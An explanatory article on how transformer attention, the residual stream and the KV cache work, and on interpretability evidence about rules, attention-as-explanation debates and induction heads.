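# How transformer attention and the context window implement computation and working memory

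## How attention works and what the context window holds

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, usually text, by letting each position draw information from other positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most language models now use it, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Given some text, a transformer language model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To produce a longer answer, the surrounding software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

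A transformer has no separate part for rules, relations or memory. Any rule it applies or fact it holds for later use depends only on the weights set during training and on lookups into the text so far. The context window is the span of tokens these lookups can reach. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations behind a network's behaviour, have spent several years working out what the lookups do.

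### One token's path through the model

Most current language models are decoder-only: they keep the half of the 2017 design that writes text and drop the encoder, which read the source sentence. Take the three-token text "Paris is in", which a trained model will probably continue with "France". (Real text divides less neatly. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, give the example of "Ralph", which is typically one token after a space and two, "R" and "alph", without one.)

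The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) from a table learned in training. These vectors had 512 components in the original transformer and can have tens of thousands in large models. Attention by itself does not account for word order, so the model also needs information about each token's position. Vaswani and colleagues added a fixed pattern of sine and cosine values to each embedding; learned position vectors gave nearly identical results.

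From here on, each position has a running vector of its own, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as two additions:

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\mathrm{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream as it enters the layer, $\mathrm{Attn}(h)$ is the information the attention heads bring in from the current and earlier positions, and $\mathrm{MLP}(h')$ is the result of a further transformation at each position separately. Each layer only adds to the stream, so the vector after the last layer equals the original embedding plus everything the layers have written. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but lets all layers exchange information.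 What a layer writes persists until a later component cancels it by adding its negative, and the researchers saw hints that some components do this. Different kinds of information can also occupy different directions in the vector space without interfering with each other. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) explains that this is how attention heads can recover information written many layers earlier at another token's position.

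The second addition comes from the MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron), which applies the same function to every position without looking at the others. In the original transformer the function was

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \max(0,\, xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

The matrix $W_1$ expands the 512 components to 2,048, the maximum sets negative numbers to zero, $W_2$ reduces the result back to 512, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are learned offsets. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common interpretation of this formula, in which each column of $W_1$ detects a pattern in the incoming vector and the corresponding row of $W_2$ is what the layer adds when that pattern is present. In the example, an attention head might carry information about Paris to the position of "in", and an MLP layer might then add a vector that favours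 "France". In real models, the roles of attention heads and MLP layers are less distinct. MLP layers have also been harder to explain than attention. Elhage and colleagues left them out of most of their analysis and called this a major weakness.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an unembedding matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for each entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Ferrando and colleagues point out that because the final vector is a sum, researchers can work out how much each head and each MLP layer contributed directly to the logit for "France".

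### The attention lookup

An attention head starts by multiplying the residual stream at each position by three learned matrices. The products are a query (what the position looks for), a key (what it offers for matching) and a value (what it passes on). The head then computes

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the queries, keys and values of all positions, one row per position. The sign $\top$ turns the rows of $K$ into columns, so that $QK^{\top}$ contains the dot product of every query with every key. A dot product multiplies two vectors component by component and adds up the results; it comes out large when they are long and point the same way. The number $d_k$ is the length of a key, 64 in the original model. Softmax works on one row at a time and turns a position's match scores into positive attention weights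 that add up to one. The multiplication by $V$ then averages the values with those weights. (Attention weights are distinct from the model's weights, also called parameters. Training sets the parameters once, while the attention weights come out anew for each text.)

Suppose a head's query at the position of "in" has dot products of 32, 8 and 0 with the keys of "Paris", "is" and "in". Dividing by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ gives match scores of 4, 1 and 0.

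| Position | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 4 | 54.60 | 0.94 | (10, 0, 0) |
| is | 1 | 2.72 | 0.05 | (0, 10, 0) |
| in | 0 | 1.00 | 0.02 | (0, 0, 10) |

Each weight is the number in the third column divided by the column's sum, 58.32. The weights don't add up to exactly one only because of rounding. With the invented values in the last column, the head's output is about (9.4, 0.5, 0.2), a blend of mostly the value of "Paris" with traces of the other two. No finite score gives a weight of exactly zero, so each further position in a long text takes some share of the total. A final learned matrix converts the blend into a vector of the residual stream's length, and the head adds that vector to the stream.

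Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ shrinks the scores. Without it, the scores in the example would be 32, 8 and 0, and "Paris" would receive a weight within one ten-billionth of 1. That would make the lookup cleaner, but Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large dot products push softmax into a region where its output barely responds to small changes, leaving the training procedure with almost no signal about which way to adjust the parameters.

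During training, the model receives whole passages and predicts every next token in them at once, so without a mask the position of "in" could look ahead to "France". If the key of "France" scored 6, it would get 87% of the weight, and the model would learn to copy answers. The causal mask prevents this by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity before softmax. Since $e^{-\infty}$ is zero, those positions get no weight, and the weights in the table stay the same. Each position can therefore draw only on itself and earlier positions.

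### Why many heads, and why many layers

A head produces one average per position. If the position of "in" needs both the name of the city and the tense of the verb, a single head has to mix the two. Vaswani and colleagues gave this averaging as their reason for running several heads in parallel. They used eight heads of 64 components each, which take about as much computation as one head of 512 components. Singh (2026) reports in *Not All Attention Is Equal* that a model with 70 billion parameters has thousands of heads.

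Elhage and colleagues showed that the heads in a layer operate independently, each adding its own output to the residual stream, and that each head does two separable jobs. Its queries and keys determine which positions it attends to, and its value and output matrices determine what those positions contribute. This separation causes errors that Elhage and colleagues often found in models with one attention layer. For example, a head that attends from the current word to an earlier "keep" can raise the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". But once the head attends to "keep", the current word does not affect which next words become more likely, so the same head also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

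Adding more heads to a layer gives only limited relief, because they all read the same vectors and only heads in a later layer can use their output. Elhage and colleagues compare transformers with zero, one and two attention layers. With no layers, a transformer can only predict the next token from the current one, for example "Obama" from "Barack". One attention layer adds associations between an earlier token, the current token and the next. In a two-layer model, what a first-layer head writes into the stream can enter the queries, keys or values of a second-layer head, which they call composition. The second-layer head can thus search for information that the first-layer head computed and that appears nowhere in the tokens themselves. They think a two-layer model resembles a program running an algorithm, while a one-layer model resembles a set of lookup tables. Their models were toys without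 MLP layers; GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96 attention layers and 96 MLP layers.

### What the context window holds

The context window holds the current sequence: instructions, a question, pasted documents, and the tokens the model has produced so far. Singh gives its size as 128,000 tokens for several production systems, with designs moving towards a million. The later layers of a model use keys and values rather than the text itself.

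*KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes two phases of generation. In the first, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and stores the keys and values of every token at every layer in the KV cache. In the second, decoding, the model processes only the newest token at each step. It computes that token's query, key and value, adds the key and value to the cache, and compares the query with all the stored keys. The cache omits queries because, as *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes, the attention output at the current position uses only the current query but the keys and values of all tokens up to that point.

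The cache began as a way to save time by not recomputing the same keys and values at every step. It gives the right answer only because the causal mask stops later tokens from altering the vectors at earlier positions. An entry therefore never goes out of date, and in ordinary use the model writes it once and reads it at every later step, as *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) describes. The cache takes up more memory with each token, so many recent models store less per token. In grouped-query attention, which Llama 3 uses, several heads share one set of keys and values. DeepSeek-V3 stores a single compressed vector per token and layer, from which it can rebuild the keys and values.

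An entry in the cache can hold information about the text before its token as well as the token's identity. The model computes the entry for "Paris" at the twentieth layer from a residual stream to which nineteen layers have already added, so the entry can reflect whatever those layers computed from the preceding text. It cannot reflect anything that comes afterwards. If a prompt gives a long list and then a question about it, the question's tokens can attend to the list's entries but cannot change them, because the model computed those entries without any information from the question.

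The key-value cache differs in kind from the knowledge stored in a model's parameters. *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics* (2026) contrasts the parameters, which are the same for every token and every text, with the cache, which grows with the length of the text. The parameters can supply the fact that Paris is in France without any hint in the prompt. Only the context can supply the fact that a certain traveller's flight leaves at 6:40, and that information is gone once the text is gone, because reading a prompt doesn't change the parameters. Training also determines how a model reads its context, because the matrices that make queries, keys and values are parameters. The two sources can conflict, as when a prompt opens with "In this story, Paris is in Norway", and both can contribute to the residual stream at the position where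 the model has to name the country.

Chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out as tokens before its answer. Like other generated tokens (*BeaconKV*, 2026), each of these tokens adds its keys and values to the cache, so later steps can look up what earlier steps produced.

### Methods for looking inside a model

A head's attention pattern is the set of weights it gives to each earlier position on a particular input. The row 0.94, 0.05, 0.02 in the table is part of one. Patterns are the easiest thing to inspect and a good source of guesses about what a head does, but they are weak evidence that those guesses are right. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) recounts how early studies found heads whose patterns linked verbs to their objects, such as "baked" to "cake", and how researchers took such patterns as explanations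 of the model's behaviour. Later experiments undercut those explanations. In 2019, Jain and Wallace found that very different attention patterns could produce identical predictions. The same year, Serrano and Smith found that removing highly attended tokens often had little effect, while removing tokens with low attention was sometimes catastrophic. One reason is that the formula multiplies each weight by a value, so a weight of 0.94 on a value close to zero adds almost nothing to the head's output.

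Ablation tests a guess by removing a component. In the running example, a researcher could set one head's output to zero and see whether the probability of "France" drops. Zero is an unnatural input for the layers above, so many studies instead use the head's average output over a dataset or its output on another prompt. Kadem and Zheng report that Michel and colleagues ablated each head individually in BERT, an earlier transformer with 144 heads that reads text in both directions, and found that most mattered little. Those heads may still do something useful. If two heads do the same job, removing either one changes little, though removing both may greatly reduce performance, and later components sometimes compensate for a missing head. A large drop after ablation is therefore more informative than a small one, although it does not show what the head computes.

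Activation patching, which some authors call causal mediation analysis, is more precise. It copies internal activity from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes. Suppose a model completes "Rome is in" with "Italy" and "Paris is in" with "France". A researcher runs the Rome prompt but replaces the activity at one chosen place with the activity recorded there during the Paris prompt. In an illustration by Ferrando and colleagues, replacing an MLP output this way flips the prediction from "Italy" to "France". Such a flip is evidence that the patched activity carries whatever distinguishes the two prompts, and because the prompts differ only in the city, there are few things this could be. To narrow down what the activity represents, the researcher can patch only one or a few directions within a vector. The choice of the second prompt determines what the experiment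 tests, and designing good pairs takes considerable work.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's internal vectors. To find out whether a layer encodes the sentiment of a sentence, for example, one collects the vectors for many positive and many negative sentences and fits a direction that separates them. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024), which examines cases where prompt and stored knowledge disagree, gives the usual form:

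$$P(y=1 \mid x) = \sigma(xW)$$

Here $x$ is the internal vector, $W$ is the learned direction, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. A successful probe shows that the vector contains the information in a form that is easy to read off. The model may not use it, and only an intervention such as patching or ablation along the same direction can show whether it does.

Researchers must choose a concept before they can use a probe, but they can use sparse autoencoders to try to find concepts. Sparse autoencoders also address the problem that single neurons, the individual numbers inside an MLP layer, often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vector $h$ as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, $h \approx Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and nearly all entries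 of $z$ are zero. Each direction is a candidate feature, which researchers label by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to "bank" in every sense. In a larger dictionary, it may split into one feature for investment banks and another for river banks.

A feature for "starts with S" can fail to activate on the word "short" because a more specific feature for "short" has absorbed part of it. Two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features, and the shared features tend to be frequent and semantically clear. A plausible label on a feature is therefore weak evidence until a researcher has strengthened or suppressed the feature and seen the model's behaviour change as expected from the label.

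## What counts as a rule or a relation, and what counts as evidence of one

These methods can show that a model applies a rule only if "rule" is defined so that an experiment could show otherwise. Suppose a prompt contains the lines "sun hat sun" and "pen cup pen", followed by the unfinished line "dog cat". A person would probably continue with "dog", because the first two lines have the pattern ABA, in which the third word repeats the first. A language model that also writes "dog" could be doing so for any of several reasons.

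### Four ways to continue "dog cat"

A memorised association is a stored link between a particular input and a particular output. If "dog cat dog" occurred often in the training text, the model may continue "dog cat" with "dog" whatever the rest of the prompt contains, but this association doesn't help it continue "dog hat".

A pattern tied to particular tokens covers more cases but still depends on which tokens appear. For example, a model could have learned separately for each common word, such as "dog" or "sun", that the word is likely to return soon after it appears. This model can continue "dog hat" even if that pair never appeared in its training data, but it has learned no such pattern for an invented word such as "blicket". The "keep … in mind" associations in one-layer models are also tied to tokens in this way.

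A relation is not tied to particular tokens. For example, "same as" holds between the first and third words of both "dog cat dog" and "blicket wug blicket". A model that represents this relation can distinguish both lines from "blicket wug wug", but recognising the match in a complete line does not guarantee that the model can fill in a missing word.

A rule over variables does supply it. A variable is an internal representation of a role, such as "first item", that stays the same whatever token fills it. The ABA rule takes two fillers and returns three items:

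$$(A, B) \mapsto (A, B, A)$$

To apply the rule to "blicket wug", a model has to link A to "blicket", work out from the examples that the missing item is A, and turn A back into "blicket".

Invented words are therefore the obvious test, but a model can pass it without the rule. A head that always copies the token before the current one would continue "dog cat" with "dog" and "dax wug" with "dax", without representing a first item. This shortcut fails if the first word takes up two tokens, say "blick" and "et", because the head would then copy only "et". It also fails if the examples follow the pattern ABB, where the right continuation of "dog cat" is "cat". The test words also should not appear earlier in the prompt, because an induction head could then finish the line by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it.

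### Where symbols explain a neural network

Even a perfect score on a careful version of this test shows only that the model behaves as if it followed the rule. A table could list the correct third word for every ordered pair of different words drawn from a thousand, 999,000 entries in all. Its entries would match the rule exactly, and the rule would be a useful one-line description of them. But the table would contain no mechanism that carries out the rule. No part of it would represent A, and it would have no entry for a 1,001st word. The claim that a model contains such a mechanism is about the steps between input and output.

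David Marr, who studied vision, drew a similar distinction in 1982. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues summarise his three levels of description in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025). The computational level describes the problem a system solves and its ideal solution. The algorithmic level describes the representations and processes that approximate this solution, and the implementation level describes their physical form. "Return the first item" describes a model at the computational level. An account in which some heads represent "first item" and others retrieve the word would be algorithmic, and the implementation is arithmetic on chips.

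A formal system such as logic can define which answers are correct, or it can be a hypothesis about the steps someone takes to reach them. Correct answers make it tempting to infer that someone followed those steps, and an older tradition in cognitive science used behaviour of this kind to argue that the mind works with symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". A mind that combines symbols by rules has this property automatically, whereas the neural networks of the time did not.

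The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus based a related argument on the ABA pattern. In 1999, he and his colleagues reported that seven-month-old infants who had heard syllables in this pattern, such as "ga ti ga", could tell it from the pattern ABB even when both were made of new syllables. Marcus concluded that the infants had abstract rules over variables, and that networks which learn only links between particular inputs and outputs could not generalise this way.

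Griffiths and colleagues think that people's ability to produce new sentence structures and to infer and combine new rules is no longer strong evidence that human minds work with symbols at the algorithmic level, because modern networks without built-in symbols can do these things too. About 67% of the sentences produced by GPT-2, a 2019 language model, had a syntactic structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. Even small networks can infer and combine new rules in a fairly human way after meta-learning, which is practice on many short learning problems.

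Griffiths and colleagues keep a role for symbols at the computational level. Networks acquired their abilities from data that symbolic systems generated, including language, computer code and mathematics, so the system a network approximates helps explain why it behaves as it does. How networks work at the algorithmic level remains open. Griffiths and colleagues allow that a network might implement a traditional symbolic system, or might work so differently that talk of symbols is misleading, and they expect the truth to lie somewhere in between.

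The success of transformers counts against Marcus less than it may seem to, because they might succeed by having learned something like the variables he considered necessary. In a transformer, information at one position can direct attention to another, which Griffiths and colleagues compare to the way symbolic programs look up memory addresses. Failures don't settle whether a transformer uses rules, because a mechanism for a rule could exist and still be overridden by a competing association on some inputs. Misspellings and changes in capitalisation can lead language models to answer dangerous requests unsafely, which looks unlike rule-following, but people also make unsystematic errors. For example, both humans and models judge the validity of an argument less well when their knowledge of the world interferes.

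### Attention patterns as explanations

Attention patterns show where a head's information comes from, so they seem to offer a direct view of the algorithmic level. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether this view is reliable. Most of their models were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and keep one vector per word. A single attention step then took a weighted average of these vectors and passed it to a classifier. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

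Attention weights agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's importance. One such measure is the gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and gradients averaged about 0.44, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It was 0.07 for newsgroup posts about baseball and 0.21 for those about hockey. In a simpler model where each vector depended on only one word, the correlations were about 0.67 and above 0.7. A likely reason for the gap is that a recurrent network's vector for "waste" also contains information about the surrounding words, so a large weight at that position need not mean that the word itself mattered. The same caution applies to transformers, where each position's residual stream picks up information from earlier positions. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients are not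 ground truth, which limits what the correlations can show. *Order in the Court* (2021) describes explanation methods in general as prone to disagree with one another.

To find their very different attention patterns, Jain and Wallace searched, for each text, for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but the model gave the same probability that the review was negative. For hospital records that indicated diabetes, however, changing the weights did tend to change the prediction, perhaps because a few words were enough to identify the diagnosis.

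Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the search for alternative attention weights. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, so alternatives are unsurprising when the search can adjust 179 weights and has to preserve only one output number. The search also set the weights directly, whereas a model computes them with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. And finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

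They also ran their own experiments. On two news datasets, forcing all attention weights to be equal hardly reduced performance (on one, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.964 to 0.960), so there was little for attention to explain. On four other datasets, they trained whole models to imitate the original predictions while attending elsewhere. This worked, though the patterns differed less from the originals than those of Jain and Wallace. Finally, they handed various sets of weights to a simple classifier that processed each word in isolation, and compared the F1 scores:

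| Weights given to the classifier | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the classifier itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the model trained to attend elsewhere | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the classifier more than the weights it learned for itself, and the alternative weights were much worse, except on anaemia. So the original weights contained information about which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter still warned against treating them as the one faithful account of how a model reached its prediction, because an explanation can be plausible to a human reader without being faithful to what the model did.

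Later work mostly supports this middle position. The removal experiments in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) also fit it, since the weights predicted importance, though noisily. Results also depend on the task. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) cites a study in which attention weights agreed with other measures when a model compared two texts, but were not faithful when it classified a single text. In *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020) identified one reason the weights can mislead. The weights themselves can carry information that later parts of the network use, so a large weight on a comma might be a signal that has little to do with the comma.

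*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why language models sometimes write a word that the prompt tells them to avoid. On the prompts that invited the word most strongly, the share of attention on the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. The share on "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. These averages over heads and layers don't help explain why some attempts failed, though they could hide a difference in a single head.

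Attention patterns can still help researchers decide what to test. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, treated the attention patterns of StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models, as images and trained a vision model on them. From the patterns alone, they could predict whether a Java code completion would be correct with 55% to 70% accuracy, depending on the task. Removing selected heads then raised the code model's accuracy by up to 13.6%, while removing too many made it collapse. Because this second result comes from an intervention, it shows that some of the selected heads were reducing accuracy, which the images alone could not show.

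### A stress test of claims about head roles

Ablation does not show what a head computes, partly because, as Kadem and Zheng note, one head can serve different functions depending on context. Researchers therefore often add a probe that reads task information from the head, and restore the head's activity to see whether the model's performance recovers. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, asked whether heads that pass all these tests would also pass a harder one: if a head's activity represents "add", copying it into a subtraction prompt should make the model add.

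Quirke studied instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on short problems about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times. For each kind of problem, he searched for up to five heads whose ablation harmed performance on that kind more than on the others. The search found a cleanly selective set of heads in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task, counting a control task on factual recall. Simple probes on the selected heads identified the kind of problem with accuracies between 0.76 and 0.93.

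On Qwen's clock-time problems, ablation and restoration suggested that one attention head was specialized for time arithmetic, but patching did not show that it carried the operation. Ablating the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, to about 15% of its former probability. The largest drop on any other task was 0.486. For the most important of these heads, which is in the first layer, restoring normal activity at the prompt's positions repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then copied this head's activity from a time-addition prompt into a matched time-subtraction prompt, and the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. Copying between two prompts that asked for the same operation produced a larger rise of 1.338, so the patch had moved something general about the source prompt rather than the operation.

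Quirke lists eight heads or sets of heads that passed the first three tests at the prompt's positions, and all eight failed to transfer. In five cases, the patch did almost nothing or pushed the answer in the wrong direction. In the other three, control patches had comparable effects. He also tried adding a direction in Qwen's residual stream that clearly distinguished plus from minus inside expressions such as $(a \pm b) \times c$, but it never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way.

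These failures mean more if the method could have detected a success. In one check, Quirke added a direction derived from worked examples to prompts that left the task unspecified, and Qwen's success rate rose from 26.7% to 80%. The same direction failed when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. In another, he trained a toy transformer three times to add and subtract. One of the three runs developed a compact internal state for the operation, and changing that state switched the answer in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the best control. Neither check tested whether a head in a full-sized model could override an explicit instruction, which the main experiment required. A subtraction prompt still contains the request for subtraction, and other heads may read it again.

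The study is therefore weak evidence that these models have no portable representation of an operation, but much better evidence that necessity, decodability and repair together are not enough to show that a model has one. Its other limits are a single author, 25 problems per task, full transfer tests in only about 8 of the 15 main combinations, and no equivalent test of MLP layers or larger groups of heads.

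### Tests for a rule-like mechanism

For the ABA pattern, the transfer test can distinguish a variable from a token. One prompt has examples that follow ABA and ends in "dog cat". Another has examples that follow ABB and ends in "blicket wug". The correct continuations are "dog" and "wug". The test copies the proposed component's activity from the first prompt into the second. If the component represents the role "first item", the model should write "blicket". If it represents the word itself, the model should write "dog". If it plays no part in the choice, the answer should remain "wug".

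A claim that a model contains a mechanism for the rule should pass this test and several others:

- The model completes the pattern with unfamiliar words of varying token length, and changes its answer when the examples change from ABA to ABB.
- Ablating the component harms these completions more than it harms other tasks with the same words.
- The component's activity depends on a word's role in the pattern and stays similar when another word takes that role.
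- The patch has a larger effect than control patches from prompts with the same rule, from prompts with the same answer, and from random activity of the same size.
- Before anyone reads a failed patch as evidence against the mechanism, the same method succeeds on a comparable state that is known to exist.

The mechanism should also work when the wording changes. Researchers traced a circuit in GPT-2 that completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Griffiths and colleagues report that this circuit breaks when the syntax changes slightly, although many components of such circuits reappear in other tasks. A result from a single template may therefore show what a head can contribute without showing that the model has a general rule.

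## Attention heads that match and copy patterns

Induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying, are the best-understood example of attention behaving like a rule. Implementing this rule requires at least two heads in different layers.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

Elhage and colleagues call the parts of a head that do its two separate jobs the query-key circuit (where to look) and the output-value circuit (what to copy). In a model with one attention layer and no MLP layers, both circuits reduce to tables over the vocabulary. For an earlier token $a$ and the current token $b$, leaving out a constant scaling factor, the entries are

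$$\text{score}(b,a) = e_b^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, e_a, \qquad \text{effect}(a) = W_U W_O W_V\, e_a$$

Here $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the two tokens' embeddings. $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ produce queries, keys and values, $W_O$ converts the head's output into a vector for the residual stream, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The score is a single number that measures how well the query of $b$ matches the key of $a$. The effect is a list with one number per vocabulary entry, for how much attending to $a$ raises or lowers that entry's logit as the next token.

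Combining an entry from each table gives a skip-trigram, one of the three-token associations that a one-layer model learns. For example, an earlier "Israel" and a current "K" raise the probability of "nes", as in "Knesset". With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has roughly 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues think the algorithm in such a model is no longer mysterious, but that nobody could keep all of it in mind.

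Most of these heads copy tokens. By one summary measure, attending to a token tended to raise that token's probability in 10 of the 12 heads. But a head in a one-layer model copies a token only to places where training has made that token likely to come next. For example, some heads attend from "R" to an earlier " Ralph" and then raise the probability of "alph". This works because the parameters link those particular tokens, so it would not work for an invented name.

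### How an induction head completes a pattern

Suppose a text contains the invented word "blicket", which the model splits into "blick" and "et", and "blick" later appears again. An induction head predicts "et" in three steps:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head at the position of "et" attends one place back and adds to the residual stream there the information that the preceding token was "blick".
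2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its keys from this added information, so the key at "et" encodes "preceded by 'blick'". The query at the second "blick" encodes the current token, and the two match.
3. The output-value circuit copies the token at the matched position, which raises the logit of "et".

The identity of "et" hardly affects the match, though it matters for the copying. A standard single layer can't match on the preceding token, because its key at "et" would have no information about that token. When the current token hasn't appeared earlier, the induction heads in Elhage and colleagues' two-layer model attend to the first position and add almost nothing.

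"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" tested induction heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow each other doesn't help with such a sequence, but the heads still attended to the right places. The paper also checked the parameters and found that in all the induction heads, the matrix for matching strongly favoured pairs of identical tokens, and the matrix for copying strongly favoured the attended token. The parameters are much better evidence of matching and copying than an attention pattern alone, though they come from a small model without MLP layers.

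An induction head therefore predicts B after "A B … A", whatever tokens A and B are. It checks whether two tokens are the same, which none of the skip-trigrams can do in general. But its rule is fixed and requires an earlier copy of the current token. If the ABA examples are followed by a new line "dog cat", the head finds no earlier "cat", and it has no representation of "first item" that it could use to find "dog".

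### How much in-context learning these heads explain

In-context learning is a model's ability to use its prompt to make better predictions, without any change to its parameters. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in transformers of all sizes. They measured it by comparing a model's loss at the 500th token of a text with its loss at the 50th. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A few-shot test instead measures whether a model can do a task after seeing several worked examples.

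The first evidence came from tracking 34 models during training. In models with more than one layer, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens was below 0.15 nats early in training, then rose abruptly to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. A difference of 0.4 nats means the models gave the later token about 1.5 times the probability. Induction heads formed over the same period. One-layer models showed neither change. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" after an earlier "Dursley", but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier instances of "Mrs" were followed by "Dursley".

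Two things that appear together may have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggested that a model may be learning at this stage to combine heads across layers in general, with induction heads as only one of the results. They also had only about 15 snapshots of each larger model, so a coincidence in timing is less surprising for those models.

To go beyond correlation, they changed the architecture. Each head could now mix the key of a token with that of the token before it:

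$$k'_j = \alpha\, k_j + (1-\alpha)\, k_{j-1}$$

The model learns a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 for each head. This gives a single layer the shifted keys that otherwise require a previous-token head. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual.

The strongest evidence came from ablation. Removing induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of the in-context learning. In small models with MLP layers it also caused a large drop, but there the heads might matter partly through their effect on MLP layers. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models, which went up to 13 billion parameters. They graded their own evidence as follows:

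| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also gives examples from large models of heads that copy random sequences but can match more loosely. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model attended to the corresponding words in translations between English, French and German. Another was tested on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At each colon, about 65% of its attention went to earlier lines of the right category, compared with the 25% expected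 if attention were spread evenly over four equally common categories. These hand-picked examples show that matching need not be literal, but not how much such heads contribute overall or whether they match on abstract roles, as the "symbolic" induction heads of later research are supposed to.

Later experiments confirm that induction heads contribute to copying but find a smaller role for individual heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that ablating a model's five strongest induction heads removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain from repeated text, depending on the model. The smallest losses were in GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large, where other heads compensated. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), all eight small open models had heads with high induction scores, but removing the highest-scoring head had a weak or non-significant effect in the GPT-2 family. Removing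 the MLP layer at the same depth did at least as much damage as removing the head.

Which heads form also depends on the model's other components. The 1.7-billion-parameter models in *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) have a built-in component for copying. They copied random sequences better than ordinary models did, despite having only 4 induction heads compared with 13 to 15. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that training on longer contexts delays the appearance of induction heads.

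Copying alone can't solve every few-shot task. It works when the answer is in the prompt, as when the task is to return the first word of a list. But it can't complete "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", an example from *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), because "Cairo" isn't in the prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) attributes few-shot performance mainly to function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that the examples demonstrate. These heads overlap little with induction heads and tend to sit slightly deeper in the model, but the two types aren't cleanly separated, because function-vector heads also have fairly high induction scores.

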